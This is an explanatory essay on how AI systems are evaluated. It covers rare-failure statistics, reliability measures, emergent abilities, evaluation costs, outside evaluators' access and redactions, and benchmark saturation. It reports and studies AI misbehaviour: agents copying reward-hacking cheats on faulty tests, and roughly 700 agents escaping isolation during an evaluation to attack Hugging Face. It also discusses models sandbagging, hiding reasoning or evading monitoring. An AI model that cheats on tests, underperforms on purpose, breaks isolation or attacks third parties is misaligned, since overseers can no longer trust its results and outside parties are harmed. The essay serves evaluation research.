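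The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different software pipeline, which they have since corrected.

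Finding the rarest failures would still take more conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Outsiders have even less data, because the private conversations belong to the developer. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least in ordinary chat.

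### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also separate an agent that can do a job from one that does it dependably. The measure pass@k suits an attacker, who needs only one success in k attempts. A company whose agent handles refunds cares about the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced this as pass^k. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then

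pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks

On the benchmark's shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run, but it succeeded on all eight runs of a task only about 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The real figure is higher because the agent was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest would produce almost exactly these two results.

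Models newer than GPT-4o have the same weakness. On *E-Bench* (2026), where agents make changes inside realistic software products, Kimi K3 had the highest average, at 74%. It completed 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 59% all three times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 58%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

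An evaluator needs at least k runs of every task to estimate pass^k, and preferably more. With exactly eight runs, a task with seven successes contributes zero to pass^8, even though an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time. The problem is larger for safety. A model that must never take a certain action has to avoid it every time it is used, so k reaches the millions, and no evaluator can measure pass^k directly at that scale.

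### Abilities that appear abruptly

Some abilities don't appear in a test because the model is too small or has had too little training. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities don't improve gradually with size, which makes them hard for evaluators to anticipate. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On several benchmarks, models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply.

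*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the choice of metric could create the jump. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability a, independently, its score is a¹⁰. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and when a reaches 0.99, the score is 90%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Scoring single tokens, or the probability the model gives to the right answer, removes the jump in many of the reported cases.

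A similar explanation fits tasks with several steps of reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a new benchmark. Models with less training compute scored near zero, and scores rose suddenly as compute increased. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the five best models' performance on each intermediate step, but failed on the last step, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Division is hardly a new ability for a large model, so the more likely cause is that errors in the earlier steps accumulate and make the final answer wrong.

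Later work doesn't support dismissing every jump in this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports cases in which the results of models trained from different random starting points fall into two groups. The average over many such models can then rise gradually even though any single model changes abruptly.

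Researchers also disagree about what the jumps consist of. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models are mainly better at using examples in the prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. If that is right, some abilities that seem new are old ones that the model can now apply to the test.

The objection about metrics gives evaluators a reason to score the intermediate steps of a dangerous task, because progress on those steps may give warning before the first complete success. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a computer network either gets in or fails, so smooth improvement in each step can still lead to a sudden change in what an attacker can do.

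### Behaviour that needs many agents

Testing agents one at a time can't show how they affect one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

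Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected helped, but gave weak protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works.

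Some of the apparent group effect came from the instructions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it for team members with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. Seeing a teammate's cheat had a separate effect, since it also increased cheating when the instructions stayed the same.

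The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any marks. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, which left 191 free to choose. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

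Then Vaid gave the networks a second problem, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Whether cheating carries over depends heavily on the set-up.

The second problem also shows why the 3/n rule can mislead here. If the 3,055 agents were independent, the rate of cheating would have to be below about 0.1%. But agents in a network influence one another, so either many cheat or almost none do. Seen as 12 networks without an outbreak, the same result leaves room for outbreaks in up to 22% of networks. When agents come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between members of a group, n agents carry about as much information as

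n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 191 free agents in a network and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,292 free agents would be worth about 115.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads much better than how often it starts. The network results also may not apply to other models, because the networks used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested did copy.

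In July 2026, an outbreak occurred outside a designed experiment, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how they were scored. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

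The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, in part because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. No number of single-agent runs would have revealed this. The evaluation is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones, since most of the agents joined something that a few had started. It proves that such coordination is possible, but provides little evidence of how often it would happen in similar evaluations.

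Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the event afterwards and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

A small evaluator can study part of the problem more cheaply by showing a single agent a record with a planted cheat, as Vaid did in several experiments. This costs little more than an ordinary run. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. But the evaluator has to know in advance what to plant, and this method wouldn't reveal a strategy that agents invent together.

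### What the runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for the 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks, at an average of $1.84 a run. At this price, 1,000 clean runs cost about $1,800, and the three million needed to rule out a one-in-a-million behaviour cost $5.5 million. Runs with large token budgets can cost $85 each, which would raise these totals to $85,000 and $255 million.

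The $40,000 paid for only one run per task in each set-up. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, estimates that eight repeats would raise the bill to about $320,000. This would cut the error from run-to-run chance by a factor of 2.8, but wouldn't help with the error that comes from having few tasks. The article also collects the cost of testing one agent on various benchmarks:

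| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 questions for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

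The ranges are wide because models differ in price and scaffolds differ in how many tokens they use. The top figures aren't typical; *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $140 for GAIA. Spending more also doesn't reliably improve the result. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

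PaperBench is expensive because every task is a research project. With OpenAI's o1, an older model, each paper took about $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20. Marking with a second model cost another $1,320, since the marking guide has 8,316 criteria. The agent also needs a graphics processor for 12 hours per paper. Running the benchmark eight times would cost about $76,000 for one agent.

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly, as Epoch AI's figures showed, so these tests will soon be cheap to repeat. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models on harder tasks, and some of their costs don't depend on token prices.

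Showing that an agent works at an expert's level requires a human baseline, which means paying experts to do the same tasks. For METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, plus the cost of the computers they used. Longer tasks cost more. Three attempts at each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours and cost $600,000 at the same rate, and some of the attempts would fail.

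Cybersecurity tests can need an even scarcer material, unpublished software flaws. Once a flaw is public, a model may have read about it in training, which makes it less useful for testing whether models can find and exploit new ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

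Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. A score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even this expensive test would be imprecise. A flaw also loses its value for testing once the software's maker repairs it and publishes the details. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money but involve attacking other people's systems.

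### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Question-and-answer benchmarks contain far more questions than are needed to rank models. Running HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total in 2022. Perlitz and colleagues later found that they could cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, replaced MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100 and estimated models' scores on the full test to within about 2%.

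This works because many questions are redundant. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't change their order. Of the rest, many measure nearly the same thing, so a well-chosen question can stand in for dozens of others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, expresses how much a question reveals about ability. In its simplest form, the information in a question that a model answers correctly with probability p is

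I = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%.

Ndzomga applied the same idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across the benchmarks where it was possible. The remaining tasks still ranked agents well, with rank correlations of 0.90 or above in most comparisons.

Agent tests are harder to shrink for several reasons. They are already small, often with 50 to 300 tasks, and cutting a 50-task test a hundredfold would leave less than one task. The tasks also have less in common. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between success on one task and success on another was between 0.03 and 0.30, so a few tasks can't represent the rest. Each run is long and its outcome depends partly on luck, so with only 20 tasks, a few lucky runs can change the result. Finally, the scaffold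 affects which tasks an agent finds hard, so tasks selected using old scaffolds may suit new ones badly.

This last effect damages predicted scores much more than rankings. Ndzomga used the smaller tests to predict agents' scores on the full benchmarks. At best, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores. This dropped to 65% when the agent used a scaffold that hadn't contributed to the selection. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for such agents were worse than guessing the average score every time, but the ranking stayed almost right.

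The filter works well for leaderboards but poorly for finding danger, because it drops the tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents could solve, which are where a new ability would first appear. Ndzomga left SciCode, a test of scientific programming, out of the main results because it had only four tasks in the middle range. Some benchmarks can hardly be made smaller. In The Well, a collection of physics simulations, the evaluator has to train each model from scratch on every dataset, and a single new design takes about 960 hours on a high-end processor.

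### Ways to afford more runs

Filtering tasks makes rankings cheaper to produce, but it can't strengthen a claim that a behaviour is rare, because the 3/n rule depends on the number of runs, and removing tasks removes runs. The money saved can pay for repeated runs of the remaining tasks, which is worth doing when the aim is to measure reliability.

Shared logs can help researchers find rare behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues published their full logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so anyone can later search them for new behaviours without paying for new runs. If a search of all 21,730 runs found no instance of a behaviour, the upper bound on its rate in an average model, with about 2,400 runs, would be 3/2,400, or about 0.12%. Their own search found agents that looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also found leaked answers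 in one scaffold, which invalidated that scaffold's results.

The Hugging Face article argues that reusing the results of expensive tests even once would save more than all the methods of shrinking those tests combined. That seems too strong for question-and-answer tests, where shrinking already saves 99% of the cost, but it is plausible for tests of agents. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for recording test results, because evaluators now publish most of them as a single number. However, evaluators can't learn about a new model from old logs, and they can't safely publish detailed records of successful attacks or dangerous biology.

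Subsidised compute is the only one of these remedies that pays for new runs on new models, but it can make investigators dependent on the developers they investigate. METR accepts no payment from developers for its assessments, but OpenAI provided $400,000 in free credits for METR's July investigation of OpenAI's own agents. METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Public funding would remove the financial part of that dependence. It would also have to cover experts' time and unpublished flaws, which computing credits can't buy, and a larger budget helps little where a developer limits how many requests an outsider can send.

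## What access and information outside evaluators are given

Developers limit how many tokens an account may use per minute, and such a limit can decide what an outsider is able to find out. If an interface accepts L tokens a minute, m teams share that allowance and each run takes c tokens, then in T minutes one team can complete

n = L × T / (m × c)

runs. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the limit is 1 million tokens a minute, a run takes 2 million, and the evaluator has ten days of continuous use. A team with the allowance to itself completes 7,200 runs, but a team that shares it with three others completes 1,800. By the 3/n rule, a clean record then leaves room for a failure rate of 0.17% instead of 0.04%. At 50 million tokens per run, the shared allowance covers only 72 runs, and a clean record leaves room for 4%.

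### From the public interface to the weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the output. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

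An evaluator who has only the public interface tests the product as customers get it, with its refusals and its filters (separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies). This works well for testing propensity in ordinary use but poorly for testing capability, because the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. The results also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

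Evaluators can use a version of the model without safeguards to see what it could do for someone who bypassed them. They can also compare it with the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work. If the version without safeguards completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the ordinary version completed 3%, the safeguards would be blocking nearly all the help, at least against an evaluator who did not try hard to bypass them.

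Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually show customers only a summary. The raw text helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming. But if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to omit such reasoning from the text. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids such training. An outsider can't verify that from the reasoning alone, so the value of seeing the raw text depends on information about how the company trained the model.

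An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints can run the same test on versions of a model from before and after safety training to see what the training changed. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should also keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test independently.

Token probabilities, a form of grey-box access, let evaluators measure some rare choices with far fewer samples. If a model has a 0.01% chance of picking a forbidden option on a multiple-choice question, it would pick that option about three times in 30,000 samples. An evaluator with the probabilities can read that 0.01% from a single request. This doesn't work for an agent's long run, because there are far too many possible paths for an evaluator to add up their probabilities.

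Fine-tuning lets an evaluator change the model. If a little training on solved examples raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability and the earlier test failed to bring it out. Fine-tuning also shows how easily a thief, or a customer who can retrain the model, could remove its refusals.

The deepest technical access covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. With this access, an evaluator can, for example, look for an internal signal that accompanies deception and test whether suppressing it changes the behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Che and colleagues in which attacks using the model's internal state gave more robust results than prompts alone. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare harms also requires the weights. Developers can provide access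 to the weights without handing them over. Under "structured access", the developer lets the evaluator carry out certain operations on them through an interface.

An evaluator who has a model's weights still needs access to the company's documents and staff to learn how it uses the model, monitors it and describes it in private. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received an internal review of that report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of how much AI was speeding up its research, and five passages missing from the public version.

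Access to private documents can change an outside evaluator's conclusions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, a difference that nobody could have discovered by testing Claude. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

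### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code doesn't specify which kinds of access these phrases cover, or which kind a given model needs.

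Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

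The match between the levels and the Code's phrases is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If it is right, the Code would allow a company to give evaluators black-box access and minimal information for a much more capable model and still claim to follow best practice. The Code's phrases describe how established or new a method is, while the last column of the table ties access to how much is at stake, which is the more useful test. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, has a similar gap. It calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristic in question but doesn't define when each form of access is necessary.

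### What METR received, and on what terms

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw reasoning
- a guide for outside testers to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold
- updated answers to key parts of a questionnaire from an earlier METR project.

METR was given far more than a customer gets, but its access was still black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, because it could only send and read text. The scaffold guide is modest but valuable because it lowers the risk that an outsider will underestimate a model's abilities by running it badly.

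METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential material and would not alter conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The warning is fair, because a company can drop an informal understanding whenever it chooses.

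The material METR leaves out can be minor. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI.

Sometimes a company mainly gives evaluators information and offers only brief access to the model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own over ten working days, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A company's benchmark scores cover far more than an outsider could test in that time, but the outsider has to trust that the company ran the tests properly and reported all the relevant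 ones.

METR had more editorial freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside companies could start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

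Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If companies with embarrassing results are more likely to leave, the published findings overrepresent companies with better results, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know whether anyone left.

METR offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a regulator would probably want them. METR stands by its conclusions.

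Later in 2026, METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work ran from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The data included benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

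This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its highest-level conclusions about risk, though the conclusions themselves appear in full. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For some items, even a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts, so readers can't judge for themselves what might slow further acceleration.

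The companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the same access and was subject to the same redaction rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it. They had seen much less secret information because they relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed the most material where evaluators had deeper access, even though its formal power was weaker there. Greater access can therefore produce better-informed conclusions that the public is less able to check.

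### Why developers hold back

Anthropic said the redactions in the November assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it keeps some safety information private because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training.

Each kind of access carries its own risk. An evaluator with an unfiltered model could use it to plan a cyberattack, as could someone who took over the evaluator's account. Token probabilities can reveal trade secrets, since Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can use them to work out parts of a model's architecture. People who evaluate several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Company staff must also set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators, often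 just before a release, when they have little time.

Attacks on METR make the security worry more concrete. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation (METR, 2026).

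These risks are a better reason to control access than to refuse it. For instance, continued access to an old model through an interface exposes nothing that the first test didn't, and a time-limited account removes much of the danger of a stolen key. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with methods already used in other industries, such as reading rooms, audit trails and a dedicated contact person. This is persuasive for documents but less so for deep inspection of a model, because they describe the technical tools that would keep the model secret as still too inefficient for reliable use at scale.

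### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator who reaches a model through an interface usually can't confirm which model is answering. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the company may replace the checkpoint after the test. It may also store the weights at lower precision to save money, change hidden instructions, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Any of these changes can alter behaviour while the model's name stays the same. An evaluator who receives an unfiltered version also has to trust that it differs from the public one only in its safeguards.

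Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies showed that much can go wrong with a service even when the model stays the same. Besides the lost reasoning setting and the refused requests, it found that some hosts cut answers off. Because the models had public weights, Epoch AI could compare several hosts and see that the service was at fault. If only the developer hosted a model, the same faults would look like weaknesses of the model.

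Statistics can reveal some substitutions. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and asks whether replies from the same source resemble one another more than replies from different sources do. With k as a measure of similarity between two texts, x and x′ as replies from the trusted copy, and y and y′ as replies from the interface, the difference is

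D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sources are the same model, D is zero apart from chance variation. If the average similarity is 0.62 within the first group, 0.60 within the second and 0.58 between them, D is 0.06. To find out how large D could be by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the replies between the groups many times, recalculating D each time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this method in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77% against a range of alterations, so it caught a typical one about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

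The method needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed frontier models. They can store replies from the day of the test and compare them with later ones, but this would show only that something had changed, not what had changed or whether it mattered. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. In principle, a company could show that a reply came from particular weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues consider such proofs too inefficient at present.

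Companies also use internal models that the public never sees. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still believe its rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump, but that including its internal models makes this hard to believe. To address this problem, METR's pilot assessed each company's most capable internal models during a fixed period, and METR plans to repeat the assessment at intervals instead of waiting for releases.

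### Proposals for deeper access

Casper and colleagues, including staff from Apollo Research, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need routine white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output). They also want auditors to see the company's methods, data, documentation and internal test results. Their case that white-box access allows stronger attacks and fine-tuning is solid. It is much less certain that looking inside a model can reliably expose deception, because researchers still understand only part of what the activations represent.

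The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has examined the security risks of giving outsiders access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from the developers. They list seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. In a matrix, they give each risk an indicative severity for each of six types of access, which range from sending queries to inspecting internals, training data and computing systems. They then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

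The matrix gives developers and evaluators specific risks and controls to negotiate over. A developer that refuses access to activations would have to name the risk and explain why the matching control isn't enough. RUSI also wants common terms for levels of access, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, though the views are those of the researchers. The framework does not cover access by government regulators.

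CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, which answers part of the security objection because government staff with clearances can handle material that a company wouldn't give to a university. But the agreements are voluntary, and classified findings are even harder for the public to get than redacted ones. Government evaluators don't always get generous terms either. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI, like Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

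The most extensive arrangement places evaluators inside the company. METR had argued in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that tests before release can't establish whether a model is learning to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

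Embedded evaluators can see almost everything a sceptic would want to see, but the sceptic still has to rely on their judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to this reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor can keep a company's books confidential because everyone agrees on how to add them up, but other researchers need to see the evidence about AI risk to work out what it means.

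The November assessment supports this objection. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. A second outside opinion would help most in these conditions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the redacted material.

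## When models outgrow, cheat on or recognise the tests

Deeper access helps little if the test no longer measures anything. Models may solve nearly every task, find ways to score without doing the work, or recognise the test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models succeed so often that it no longer shows how capable they are. METR's time horizons are the best-documented case of saturation.

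### Why a time horizon requires failures

METR fits its curve by choosing the time horizon h and slope β that make an agent's observed results most probable. Only failures limit how large the fitted h can be. If an agent succeeds on every task, a larger h always makes the results more probable, so a horizon of a week fits better than one of a day, and a year fits better than a week.

A few long tasks aren't enough either. With five 16-hour tasks and a β of 0.6, an agent with a 64-hour horizon would succeed on each task 77% of the time, and an agent with a 256-hour horizon 92% of the time. With one run per task, they would average 3.8 and 4.6 successes. An evaluator who sees four successes can't tell which agent it was, although one horizon is four times the other.

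A sixth run of a task usually adds little to what the first five showed, so better estimates require new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and METR's curve were correct.

### From Opus 4.6 to a longer suite

METR began adding tasks before the problem became severe. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also warned that the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks.

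Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. A forum post by a METR employee, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, shows why the upper end was so high. Opus 4.6 solved all but five of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

With so few failures, a handful of tasks can change the result substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizon without the tasks that are publicly available online, about 15% of the suite. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR thinks Opus 4.6 did well because it is good at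 this kind of optimisation problem, not because it saw the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

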